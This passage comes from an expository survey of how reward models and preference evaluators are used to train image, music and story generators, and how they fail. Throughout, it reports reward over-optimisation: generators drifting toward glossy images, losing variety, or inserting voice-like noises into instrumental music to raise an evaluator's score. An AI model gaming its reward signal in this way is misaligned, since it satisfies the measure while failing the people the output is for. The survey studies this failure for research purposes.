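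The same bias harms some generators more than others. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, and training with HPSv2 made them excessively so, but it improved the plainer pictures from FLUX.1 Fill. As Yuan and colleagues increased the amount of training data selected by HPSv2, scores from four preference evaluators, including PickScore, rose steadily, while GPT-4's ratings fell in the later stages. Averaging the rankings of nine evaluators produced more balanced pictures and more reliable gains, but did not eliminate over-optimisation, as one would expect if the evaluators share some of their errors.

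Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, found that an updated version, HPSv2.1, overrates smooth, glossy pictures. In one example, HPSv2.1 gave a high score to an oily, overworked image generated from a prompt for minimalism, but a person did not. When Liu and colleagues trained generators on DiNa-LRM's scores for a long time, unrequested objects appeared in the pictures and the style drifted. They also warn that an evaluator working on compressed pictures may miss flaws visible only in the finished image.

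### Why maximising one score reduces variety

A generator can lose variety even if every picture it makes is good. The evaluator scores each picture separately, so the score is the same whether the generator has drawn a face once or a hundred times. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the result with an equation from the study of natural selection. Sort the pictures for one prompt into kinds, such as front views and side views of an elephant, and let w be the share of one kind. During training, that share changes at the rate

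dw/dt = w × (average score of this kind − average score of all the pictures)

If front views score slightly higher than side views, the ratio of front to side views grows exponentially until almost no side views are left. This would happen even with an evaluator that had perfect taste, unless the two kinds were exactly equally good.

The usual protection is the penalty for moving away from the original generator. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much protection it gives. If the penalty has weight τ, the generator that best satisfies the training goal makes each picture with a probability proportional to

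original probability × e^(score/τ)

Suppose two pictures are equally probable at first and one scores 0.1 higher. With τ = 0.1, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as probable as the other. With τ = 0.01, it is about 22,000 times as probable. As τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring picture (a Dirac delta). A large τ keeps the variety but prevents much improvement. The training program computes the penalty only from pictures the generator still makes, so once side views have stopped appearing, nothing in the training signal brings them back.

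Chen and colleagues call this loss "Preference Mode Collapse" and built a test of 3,200 prompts to measure it. A quarter of the prompts are for portraits of people of different ages, ethnicities and features, and a face-recognition model measures how alike the faces are. Another quarter are for paintings in one of 27 styles, and the test compares the range of the results with that of real paintings. The rest test how much the generator varies object position, brightness, contrast and saturation. The table compares FLUX.1-dev before training with three versions trained on HPSv2.1.

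| | Before training | Flow-GRPO | SRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
| Range of painting styles | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.253 |
| Variety of layout | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| Variety of light and colour | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HPSv2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.296 | 0.343 |
| Training steps for the generator | none | 300 | 20 | 20 |

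Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, achieved the highest score but lost three-quarters of the range of painting styles. Chen and colleagues propose D²-Align as a remedy. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered HPSv2.1's score for a glossy picture, bringing the score closer to human judgement. They then learned an adjustment to the list of numbers that represents the prompt, instead of adding a word, and trained the generator on the adjusted scores. The trained generator's pictures were more varied than the original's on all four measures.

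Some of that advantage may come from shorter training. D²-Align trained the generator for 20 steps, while Flow-GRPO trained it for 300. SRPO, a rival method that also used 20 steps, kept most of the variety without the adjustment. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence for the adjustment by adding it to another method prone to collapse, where they again found a better balance between quality and variety.

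DiverseGRPO makes each picture's reward depend on the whole group of pictures. It sorts the pictures for a prompt into clusters by visual similarity and adds a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the number of pictures and n is the size of the picture's cluster. If 15 of 16 pictures look alike, √(N/n) is 1.03 for each of them and 4 for the remaining one. In one run, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at step 720, and the bonus helped the generator keep producing side views.

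DiverseGRPO also changes when the penalty applies. An image generator of this type starts with random noise and removes it in steps, and the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the variety in the finished pictures. The ordinary penalty is weakest in those early steps, so DiverseGRPO applies a stronger one there and none later. At similar quality, its pictures were 14% to 19% more varied than Flow-GRPO's. However, the researchers ran Flow-GRPO without its usual penalty because they said the penalty slowed improvement too much for a useful comparison. An ordinary penalty might have preserved some of that variety.

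DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, trains on groups of similar pictures to leave out those with extreme scores, adds random noise to the list of numbers that represents the prompt, and rewards each picture for differing from the rest of its group. The researchers tested it on an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with PickScore as the reward model. The average difference between pictures fell from 0.75 to 0.38 with ordinary GRPO, 0.45 with DiverseGRPO, and 0.57 with DRIFT. DRIFT therefore prevented about half of the loss that ordinary GRPO caused. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it prevented about a third. DRIFT also scored higher on PickScore than the other training methods.

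DRIFT's reward used the same measure of difference between pictures as the test, so other measures are a fairer check. One of them is how much of the original generator's range remains, with the original at 1. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was 0.20 after ordinary GRPO and 0.30 after DRIFT. DRIFT's pictures differed more from one another than GRPO's, but the generator had still lost most of its original range.

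Losing variety also makes later selection less useful. Picking the best of 100 portraits helps little if the generator has collapsed and they are all nearly the same.

### Blind comparisons

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people preferred D²-Align's pictures. They picked 100 prompts at random and made one picture per prompt with each of five generators (the original FLUX, D²-Align and three rival methods). Twenty people saw the pictures in random order, without knowing which generator had made them, and chose the best. They chose D²-Align's picture 48% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if all five generators were equally good. D²-Align's lead was largest for detail, where it got 62% of the choices, and smaller for colour, where it got 29%.

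In a second test, 20 people looked at 80 sets of pictures and chose the generator that best showed the variety requested. For light and colour, they chose Flow-GRPO 8% of the time and the original generator 27%. People noticed the sameness that HPSv2.1's scores did not reflect. In a blind test by Yuan and colleagues, 30 volunteers also preferred generators trained on the combined evaluators.

In Chen and colleagues' first test, each of the five generators made one picture per prompt from the same random seed, and nobody hand-picked the pictures, so the preference for D²-Align reflects its training. The result shows that feedback can make a generator's pictures more appealing. Because every picture was machine-made, the test doesn't show whether people would prefer the generator's pictures to an artist's work.

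If a person picked the best of a machine's several hundred pictures for a comparison with human artists' work, that person's judgment would be partly responsible for any win. An experiment could measure this by comparing the same artists' work with three sets of pictures from one generator: a random sample, the evaluator's choices and a person's choices. The difference between the first two sets would show how much learned selection helps, and the third would show whether a person still chooses better.

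## Music: learning from which clip listeners prefer

Judging music takes longer than judging pictures, because people have to listen to both clips. Google nevertheless collected 300,000 comparisons by giving the public access to MusicLM, a model that generates music from a written description. For each description a user typed, MusicLM produced two 20-second clips, and the user could give one a trophy. Google gave no instructions on what to listen for.

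*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model only on the choices of users who had listened to both clips. The model picked the preferred clip in 60% of 15,000 held-out pairs. That figure is low partly because listeners disagree. When the researchers judged 156 of the pairs themselves, they also matched the users' choices 60% of the time. For text summaries, agreement is usually 73% to 77%.

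The formula that converts accuracy to correlation gives a rough estimate of how much better a reward model could do. If two people choose the same clip 60% of the time, their tastes correlate at 0.31. A perfect model of the taste listeners share would correlate at √0.31, or 0.56, with one listener's taste, and would predict 69% of that listener's choices. Google's reward model therefore predicted a listener's choices about as well as another person's choices would, but not as well as a perfect model of shared taste could.

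Cideron and colleagues then trained MusicLM with reinforcement learning in three ways. Raters who had listened to varied styles of music for more than six years compared clips from the trained versions with clips from the original. The win rates exclude ties.

| Version | Reward | Win rate against MusicLM |
|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R | Sound quality and fit to the description | 83% |
| MusicRL-U | Reward model trained on users' choices | 74% |
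| MusicRL-RU | Quality and fit first, then users' choices | 87% |

MusicRL-RU also won 66% of its comparisons with MusicRL-R, so the users' choices improved a generator that had already been trained for quality and fit. The researchers used those choices only for the last 1,000 training steps, because over-optimisation set in before step 2,000. They also listened to the music when deciding which stage of each training run to keep, so their judgment contributed to the win rates.

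### What the users' choices recorded

Cideron and colleagues checked whether users simply chose the clip that sounded cleaner or fitted the description better by comparing the choices with automatic measures of both. Users preferred the clip with the better fit in 51.6% of pairs and the clip with the better predicted sound quality in 53.3%, so neither measure predicted their choices much better than guessing. Removing the description from the reward model's input did not noticeably lower its accuracy, but cutting the clips to three to five seconds lowered it from 60% to 56%. A few seconds should be enough to hear whether a recording is clean, so the reward model had probably learned something about how the music develops.

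Listeners may still care about sound quality. Both clips in a pair came from the same generator and the same description, so they were probably similar in quality and in how well they fit the description, and users had to choose on other grounds. Training MusicRL-R for quality and fit produced larger differences. When researchers asked raters to consider both, the raters clearly preferred the result.

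### TuneJury: a small evaluator trained on public data

Herremans and Roy (2025) point out in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* that Google's comparisons remain private. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead combined four public collections into 17,554 training pairs. About 71% of the pairs came from AIME, a collection of comparisons by online workers. The rest came from visitors to the Music Arena website, a second group of online workers, and professional musicians. The musicians had rated songs one at a time, so the researchers paired songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point.

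TuneJury uses existing encoders, networks that turn audio or text into lists of numbers, to produce 2,048 numbers for each clip and its description. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and used the Bradley–Terry formula to train only a small network that turns those numbers into a score. This network has 2.8 million parameters and trains in about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

TuneJury picked the preferred clip in 70.9% of 2,035 held-out pairs. A version that read only the descriptions was right in 51.5%, so almost all of the useful information was in the audio. Accuracy depended heavily on the difference between the scores it gave the two clips. It was 46% when they differed by less than 0.13, which is no better than guessing, 77% for differences around 1.1, and 97% for differences above 2.64. Many of the widest differences came from the musicians' ratings, from which the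 researchers had already removed the close pairs. A system choosing among its own clips could treat a difference as small as 0.1 as almost no evidence that one clip is better.

TuneJury's 70.9% is not directly comparable with the 60% for Google's reward model, because Google's model chose between two clips from the same generator, while TuneJury often compared a clip from a strong generator with one from a weak generator. On AIME, TuneJury's average scores ranked the generators almost exactly as the listeners did (rank correlation 0.98). Some of its accuracy therefore probably comes from recognising the better generator, which does not help in picking the best of one generator's clips.

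Unlike the evaluators for pictures, TuneJury can be compared with human judges, though only roughly. Two of the researchers judged 30 pairs from Music Arena without seeing how listeners had voted. One matched the votes on 19 pairs (63%) and the other on 21 (70%). TuneJury matched the votes on 71.9% of the full set of 1,340 pairs from which those 30 came. With 30 pairs, each human figure has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so TuneJury could be better or worse than a typical listener at predicting votes. The two researchers agreed with each other on 26 of the 30 pairs, more often than either matched the votes, which suggests that the votes are noisy or reflect different tastes.

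TuneJury also underrates human music. On a separate collection, listeners rated real recordings above the output of four generators, but TuneJury ranked the recordings third. Only 2,400 of AIME's 15,600 pairs included human music, and the other collections had none. This is a serious weakness in an evaluator meant to help a generator surpass human musicians, because its scores do not reliably reflect what makes their recordings better.

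### Selecting and training with TuneJury's score

Kim and colleagues used the score for best-of-n selection with four generators, 100 descriptions and up to 32 clips per description. The winning score rose with every doubling of n, as expected, since adding clips cannot lower the highest score. The gains shrank faster than they would if scores followed a bell curve. In that case, going from 16 clips to 32 should add about 77% as much as going from 4 to 8, but for three of the four generators it added between 21% and 58% as much.

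Results on other measures were mixed. The clips' fit to their descriptions generally improved up to n = 8 and then levelled off. Three measures of how closely the clips resembled a collection of human music did not all move in the same direction. For the generator MusicGen-medium, one measure of distance from human music fell from 0.411 to 0.372, while another rose from 3.88 to 4.60. All of these measures use encoders that TuneJury also relies on, so they are not independent checks. Nobody asked listeners whether the selected clips were better than random ones.

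The researchers also optimised the score directly by adjusting the random noise their generators start from. They did this in five steps, each in the direction that raised TuneJury's score. In a third experiment, they generated 900 clips, kept the 90 with the highest scores, and trained the generator on those. The table shows the average score and the distance from human music before and after.

| Method and generator | Score before | Score after | Distance before | Distance after |
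|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the noise, TangoFlux | −0.98 | 0.58 | 4.26 | 2.05 |
| Adjusting the noise, SAO-small | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Training on the top clips, slowly | −0.26 | −0.10 | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| Training on the top clips, ten times faster | −0.26 | 0.15 | 1.76 | 2.43 |
| Three rounds of the slow training | −0.26 | −0.43 | 1.76 | 2.74 |

TangoFlux started with a low score, and raising it also moved the music closer to human recordings. SAO-small started with a higher score, and its music moved away from human recordings and fitted the descriptions slightly less well. This matches the usual pattern of over-optimisation. Training on the top clips raised both the score and the distance from human recordings. Repeating the training lowered even the score, because each round used only the narrower output of the previous round.

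Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, labelled each training clip with its TuneJury score so that they could later ask the generator for high-scoring music. The score depended partly on whether a clip contained singing, so the generator learned to insert voice-like noises into instrumental music. Its output was further from human instrumental music (a distance of 0.515) than the output of a generator whose labels came from recordings with the vocals removed (0.337). The link between singing and high scores may come from TuneJury's training data, since the generators that can sing, such as Suno and Udio, are also popular with listeners for other reasons.

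The same project reduced the harm from training on a generator's own top clips by mixing 64 of them into about 535,000 clips of human music. The average score rose from 0.03 to 0.52, and the distance from human music fell from 0.468 to 0.432. The researchers had chosen the 64 clips partly for how well they matched the descriptions, so the human music may not account for all of the improvement.

### Why newer generators need recalibration

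TuneJury was trained on votes up to January 2026. Its accuracy fell to 54% on Music Arena votes from February and March, and was 64% on votes from April. A rival evaluator's accuracy also fell, to 56% on the February and March votes. Four of the eleven generators in those two months were new to TuneJury, and it systematically misjudged clips from some of them. When listeners preferred another clip to one from ACE-Step, a new generator, TuneJury scored the ACE-Step clip higher 74% of the time. Each generator has its own timbre and mixing style, which can raise or lower the scores of all its clips.

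Kim and colleagues corrected for this by estimating a bias for each generator and subtracting it from the scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid((score A − bias of A's generator) − (score B − bias of B's generator))

They set the bias of one familiar generator to 0 and estimated the other generators' biases from new votes. Ten new votes worked as well as retraining TuneJury with 250, and about 100 raised accuracy from 55% to about 60%. The corrections did not carry over to April, when a correction based on 30 earlier votes lowered accuracy from 64% to 61%. Part of the remaining difficulty comes from the listeners, who called a tie or rejected both clips in 35% of the April comparisons.

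This correction helps compare generators, but it doesn't improve best-of-n selection from a single generator, because it shifts every candidate's score equally. To choose better among a new generator's clips, the evaluator has to learn what distinguishes those clips from one another.

### Learning from popularity

Downloads, sales and streams offer far more data than trophies, but people often choose what others have already chosen. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured this effect in two experiments with 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults. They used Music Lab, a website built for the study, where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

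In each experiment, a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so the experiment ran the same market eight times. The researchers used each song's popularity among participants who saw no download counts as a measure of its quality.

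In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than they were among people choosing independently. To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues averaged the difference in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. Social influence also increased unpredictability. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of at random. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

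Salganik and Watts (2008) later ran a similar market with 12,207 participants and showed some of them a ranking that reversed the songs' true popularity. They report in *Leading the Herd Astray* that for most songs the false popularity became real over time. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, however, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues conclude from their own experiment that social influence does not inherently make such markets unpredictable.

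For an evaluator trained on popularity, a song's lucky early lead acts like an error shared by all its listeners, so counting more downloads of that song does not remove it. Training on more songs does help if the luck is random, because then no feature of the music predicts it. But if songs in a certain style also get more advertising or better placement, the evaluator will learn to score that style higher even when the music is no better. Music Lab could measure quality separately because some participants chose songs independently. An ordinary chart has no such group and records only one history.

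Fraudulent streams are another problem. The streaming service Deezer reported in June 2025 that AI music made up 0.5% of its streams and that seven in ten of those were fraudulent (Thubron, *This AI country singer just became Billboard's number one*). An evaluator trained on such streams would partly learn which songs fraudsters chose to play.

Popularity still reflects taste to some extent. Kim and colleagues used TuneJury to score 106,401 tracks from a public music archive, and the most-played tenth averaged 1.5 points higher than the least-played tenth. But the rank correlation between score and number of plays was only 0.29, so popularity was a weak predictor of a track's score.

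### Blind tests and the "AI" label

In a November 2025 survey by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97% of listeners failed to tell machine-made songs from human ones (Music Times, *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians*, 2026). *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested 308 listeners on pairs of songs, one made with Suno, a commercial generator, and one by an independent artist. When listeners named one song as machine-made, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, 66% for pairs that sounded alike, and 75% for similar pairs with lyrics. Comparing similar songs seems to make the remaining differences easier to hear. Suno users had chosen to share these songs on Reddit, so people had already done some of the selecting.

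Listeners may fail to recognise a machine's song without preferring it. The AIME collection tests preference, and Figueiredo and colleagues summarise its result as a general preference for the AI songs. Two versions of Suno won between 67% and 69% of their comparisons, while human recordings won 59%. These comparisons were with all the other sources, so the rates do not show how often Suno beat the human recordings directly. Kim and colleagues describe most of the human recordings as amateur work. On this evidence, people prefer some machine-made music to amateur music, but we do not know how it would do against professional recordings.

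People's opinions of AI can also affect their ratings. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) tested this by playing the same 76 AI-generated tracks to three groups of listeners. On a scale from 1 to 5, the group told that the tracks were film soundtracks gave an average rating of 3.18, while the group told that AI had composed them gave 2.88. The third group, which had to guess whether each track was human or AI, gave 2.87.

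After Stammer and colleagues accounted for listeners' attitudes to AI and other personal differences, the estimated advantage of the soundtrack label fell to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant, though it is still compatible with a real effect of up to 0.43. Listeners rated Suno's tracks 0.59 higher than Stable Audio's, a larger difference than the label made. The soundtrack label may also have raised ratings by making people think of films. Because all the tracks were AI-generated, the experiment does not compare AI music with human music.

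### AI songs on the charts

Since late 2025, listeners have also bought and streamed some AI songs enough to put them on the charts. "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an act that appears to be AI-generated, topped Billboard's chart of country digital sales, according to TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart*. In April 2026, "Celebrate Me" by the AI artist IngaRose reached number one on the US and global iTunes charts, according to Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026). In August, Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) described "Rubberz" as apparently the first AI-generated hit on the Hot 100, the main US singles chart.

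The South Korean song "The Adult I Dreamed Of", released under the name MEOMURU, reached number one on the streaming service Melon's Top 100 on 13 November 2026 and stayed there for more than a week. The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) reports that two producers planned, wrote and edited the song and used Suno for the vocals. They released it in June, and it became popular after people used it as background music for short videos. MEOMURU has since won a televised music show. The Korea Daily's *AI musician Meomure* (2026) reports that producers emphasise the human curation behind AI music.

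These hits show that machine-made songs can outsell or outstream human ones, but where their makers have described the process, people did much of the creative work and the choosing. Telisha Jones, for example, writes the lyrics for the AI singer Xania Monet and uses Suno for the rest. Suno generates about 7 million songs a day, according to a company presentation cited by Music Times, so a few could become hits even if the average song were poor. A trained evaluator might find those few before the public does, but the Music Lab results suggest that it could not reliably predict which would become hits.

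## Fiction: learning from readers' votes and editors' choices

Comparing two stories takes minutes, so researchers who train story evaluators rely mostly on choices that readers and editors have already made. The main source is r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for stories written to a given premise. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs of stories from the forum. Raychev and colleagues later took their Reddit pairs from *LitBench*.

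Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the later story had more votes, because earlier stories have longer to collect them. They also balanced the lengths, because the preferred story had been longer in 65% of pairs. These filters mattered more than the amount of data. Small evaluators trained on hundreds of thousands of less filtered pairs levelled off at 65% accuracy without the posting-time filter, and at 70% without length balancing. An evaluator with 8 billion parameters, trained on the filtered pairs, picked the story with more votes in 78% of test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model without this training.

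Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested four standard reward models, which output a score without reasoning in words, on a different test, WritingPreferenceBench. The models averaged 52.7% accuracy, close to guessing. The test has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts written by language models, including fiction, poetry and advertising. Annotators with eight hours of training scored each text from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity and style, and a pair qualified if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. The researchers removed texts with grammatical or factual errors, and pairs that differed greatly in length.

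| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Reddit users | 20 language models |
| Judges | Forum readers, by voting | Trained annotators |
| Evaluators trained on similar pairs | 78% | Not tested |
| Standard reward models trained for other purposes | Not tested | 52.7% |
| General-purpose models, average | 67% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model | 71% | 49% in English, 52% in Chinese |

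Training explains part of the difference. The LitBench evaluator had learned from tens of thousands of pairs like those in its test, while the four reward models had learned from other kinds of data, and one of them was designed for mathematics. But DeepSeek-R1 had no special training for either test, and its accuracy still fell by about 20 points between them, so differences between the pairs in the two tests must also explain some of it.

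Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors and have little basis for choosing between texts once the errors are removed. Error detection probably does not explain the LitBench result, because when Fein and colleagues read 50 of their story pairs, grammatical errors and incoherence did not generally distinguish the losers. The winners more often had a twist, a joke or clever wordplay, while many losers felt dry or confusing. It may be easier to tell a lively amateur story from a dull one than to rank two competent texts by language models. The votes of many readers may also be easier to predict than the scores of three annotators, one of whom may have disagreed with the others.

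WritingPreferenceBench has problems of its own. The preferred English texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so the texts in each pair can't have been closely matched in length. Two of the four reward models have identical English results in seven of eight genres, probably because of a copying error. Leaving out both models' English results raises the average only to about 55%.

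### Reasoning before judging

Ying and colleagues also tested three evaluators that reason in words before choosing. One scored 81.8% on the English pairs, and the researchers suggest that judging creative work may require such reasoning. The other two scored only 56.8% and 62.5%, although one of them was the same size as the first. On the Chinese pairs, the three scored between 50% and 73%. Among the general-purpose models, those that reason at length did no better than the rest, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48% in English.

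In LitBench, reasoning lowered a trained evaluator's accuracy to 72%. The evaluator was trained on explanations that GPT-4.1 had written for the training pairs, so it may have learned to produce plausible reasons that had little to do with why readers voted as they did. Raychev and colleagues instead rewarded their evaluators for reaching the right verdict and let the reasoning develop on its own. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's agreement with their large reference evaluator from 60% to 83%, while training it to imitate a larger model's written reasoning raised agreement only to 65%. These results suggest that an evaluator's accuracy depends more on how it learns to reason than on whether it reasons.

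### Choosing among new machine-written stories

Fein and colleagues also tested how well their evaluator chose among a generator's own stories, the task most relevant here. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the evaluator picked the best and the worst. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers then compared the two. They preferred the evaluator's top choice 57% of the time and its bottom choice 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices agreed with readers no better than chance.

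Training on votes for human stories therefore helped the evaluator judge machine-written ones, but only a little. If its 78% accuracy had carried over, r would be about 0.77, and the stories it ranked best and worst out of 64 would differ by 3.6 standard deviations in quality. Readers should then have preferred the top-ranked story nearly every time, unless their tastes varied much more than the stories did. The test also overstates the benefit to a user, because it compares the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one, while a user without the evaluator would get an average story.

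A likely reason for the small effect is that one generator's stories are too similar. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) had one model write 16 candidates for each prompt and scored them against a list of written criteria. On a third of the criteria, every candidate got the same score, which never happened with human writing. The scores of two evaluators trained separately on human choices correlated at 0.89 across prompts but only 0.21 among candidates for the same prompt. If the scores shared only quality, each would correlate with it at √0.21, or 0.46. Selecting from such a set gains little because the evaluator's correlation with quality (r) and the spread in quality (σ) are both small.

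Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) report better results in *StoryAlign*. They tested whether evaluators could pick the preferred story from a set of four, using 1,133 sets. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Language models ranked most of the stories, and people checked those rankings. When the models strongly disagreed, people ranked the stories themselves. The best existing model, GPT-4o, picked the preferred story in 66% of sets, and the researchers' own evaluator, StoryReward, picked it in 75%.

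They then tried best-of-16 selection. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and human annotators ranked them. StoryReward's pick ranked below another evaluator's in fewer than 30% of their comparisons. StoryReward therefore selected better than the other evaluators tested, but the comparison does not measure how much it improves on a random pick.

Of StoryReward's roughly 100,000 training pairs, only about 6,000 came from readers, through readership figures from Douban, a Chinese website. Another 30,000 paired a human story with a version that a language model had deliberately altered. The researchers assumed the original was better and checked this on 20 examples. In about 10,000 more pairs, language models wrote both texts, and the preferred text was the one whose writer had seen how a person continued the story. For most of the rest, a language model chose between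 two machine-written stories.

Human originals are important in that training because most evaluators are biased against them. Xia and colleagues found that existing models did worse when the preferred story was written by a person and the alternatives by machines. StoryReward did much better on those sets, but the human story was always the right answer, so an evaluator could score well by recognising human prose without judging its quality. Such an evaluator would help a generator approach human writing, but it would be unsuitable for training a system meant to surpass it.

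*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes an evaluator that relies even more on machines. Language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro vote on pairs of stories, and only pairs on which they mostly agree go into the training data, along with some human judgements. If the models share a preference for machine-written prose, the voting may not filter it out.

A story evaluator can become less useful for training generators as it becomes more accurate. Raychev and colleagues trained generators with different versions of one reasoning evaluator. Some intermediate versions produced better generators than the final version, which scored higher on human stories. Over-optimisation also occurred with the final version. Its generator's chess-style rating from the reference evaluator peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run. A same-sized evaluator that answered immediately brought its generator to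 a peak of 961. Larger evaluators generally trained better generators, even when the evaluator was already larger than the generator.

### Three ways to predict what people choose

The LitBench evaluator learned from votes, while many other systems score work against written criteria, as the recipe loop did. Spangher and colleagues measured how much of people's taste such criteria leave out. They assembled CreativePreferences, which contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields: software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. All the judgements are observed choices, including votes, decisions by gatekeepers such as publishers, and selections by editors or prize juries. Most are totals of votes or other engagement, and about 16 million are individually recorded decisions.

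The collection has 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which stories readers voted for. For each task, the researchers built up to three predictors:

- The first uses only computer programs that check the text. For code, a program might run the tests. For a story, it might measure the length of the paragraphs or how the density of verbs changes.
- The second adds criteria written in words, which a language model applies to each text. One criterion for stories is whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages. Another is whether the prose can be read aloud without stumbling.
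- The third is a language model trained directly on the texts and people's choices, with or without the scores from the other two. Nobody has to say what makes a text good.

The researchers give each predictor a score known as AUC. It is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that people did not prefer, so it works like pairwise accuracy. The share of predictable preference that written criteria capture is

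share = (accuracy with written criteria − 50%) / (accuracy of the trained model − 50%)

In predicting votes on Reddit stories, the programs were 60.9% accurate, the written criteria 66.5% and the trained model 79.2%. The criteria captured 16.5 of the trained model's 29.2 points above guessing, or 57%. Spangher and colleagues call the remaining 43% the articulability gap, the part of taste that a model can learn from choices but that the criteria do not express. The table compares this task with others, giving accuracies in percent.

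| What the predictors had to predict | Programs | With written criteria | Trained model | Share captured by criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for Reddit stories | 60.9 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 57% |
| Wigleaf Top 50, a list of very short stories | 57.3 | 60.5 | 59.3 | All |
| Votes for jokes | 63.4 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 85% |
| Most-read BBC articles | 67.2 | 77.8 | 82.3 | 86% |
| Votes for answers to mathematics questions | 57.5 | 64.0 | 68.8 | 74% |
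| Rewards for answers to programming questions | 73.9 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 92% |

On average, written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, law and journalism. They missed the most in fiction and peer review. In humour, criteria such as misdirection followed by a reveal covered most of what makes a joke popular, although a program could check little of it. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

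Editors' and juries' selections were easier to express as criteria than readers' votes, perhaps because editors and juries have to defend their decisions, but they were hard to predict by any method. On the Wigleaf list, the criteria matched the trained model only because neither predicted much. The trained model reached 79% for acceptance by the publishing programme Kindle Scout, but with only 726 books the plausible range is 63% to 94%. Whether a serial on the website Royal Road would later get a book deal was almost impossible to predict from its text. Publishers also consider factors outside the text, such as what will sell, so their decisions are a noisy measure of literary taste.

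### Whether the gap is real

The gap could exist only because the researchers had missed the right criteria. They searched for criteria using four automatic methods and a collection of more than 53,000 that people had written for other purposes. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised accuracy on story votes from 60.7% to 66.5%, and accuracy was levelling off at 66.8%. To estimate what they had missed, they used a method from ecology that estimates how many species remain undiscovered from the number still being seen for the first time. They kept finding new criteria, but these added almost nothing to accuracy.

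Using stronger language models as judges did not close the gap either. When five models applied the same criteria to the stories, accuracy ranged from 62% with the weakest to 66% with the strongest. No literary expert wrote criteria for the study, so an experienced editor might still describe something the automatic methods missed.

The trained model might also have learned patterns unrelated to quality, such as many short paragraphs. The researchers listed 70 such features of the Reddit stories and removed the part of the model's scores that these features could predict. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 73.7%, still well above that of the criteria. Measured against this lower accuracy, the criteria capture about 70% of predictable preference rather than 57%.

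Spangher and colleagues applied this correction to thirteen tasks, and in ten of them the trained model's advantage over the criteria disappeared. They consider the correction too severe, because a feature such as length can correlate with real quality, so removing the effect of length also removes some of the effect of quality. Even so, the evidence for a gap is much better for story votes than for most other tasks.

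Two people looked for common features in texts that scored high with the trained model but not on the written criteria. They most often found clear writing, a twist and novelty. Novelty is hard to judge with a written criterion because it depends on what other people have written. Training on the whole collection gives a model some information about that. But ideas lose their novelty with repetition, so a fixed evaluator would keep rewarding a twist long after a generator had made it familiar.

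### What selection by written criteria loses

The gap affects which stories a system picks. Among human-written stories for the same prompt, the trained model's top choice was high-voted 6 percentage points more often than the top choice under the criteria. When the two choices differed and only one was high-voted, the high-voted story was the trained model's choice 1.5 times as often as it was the choice under the criteria.

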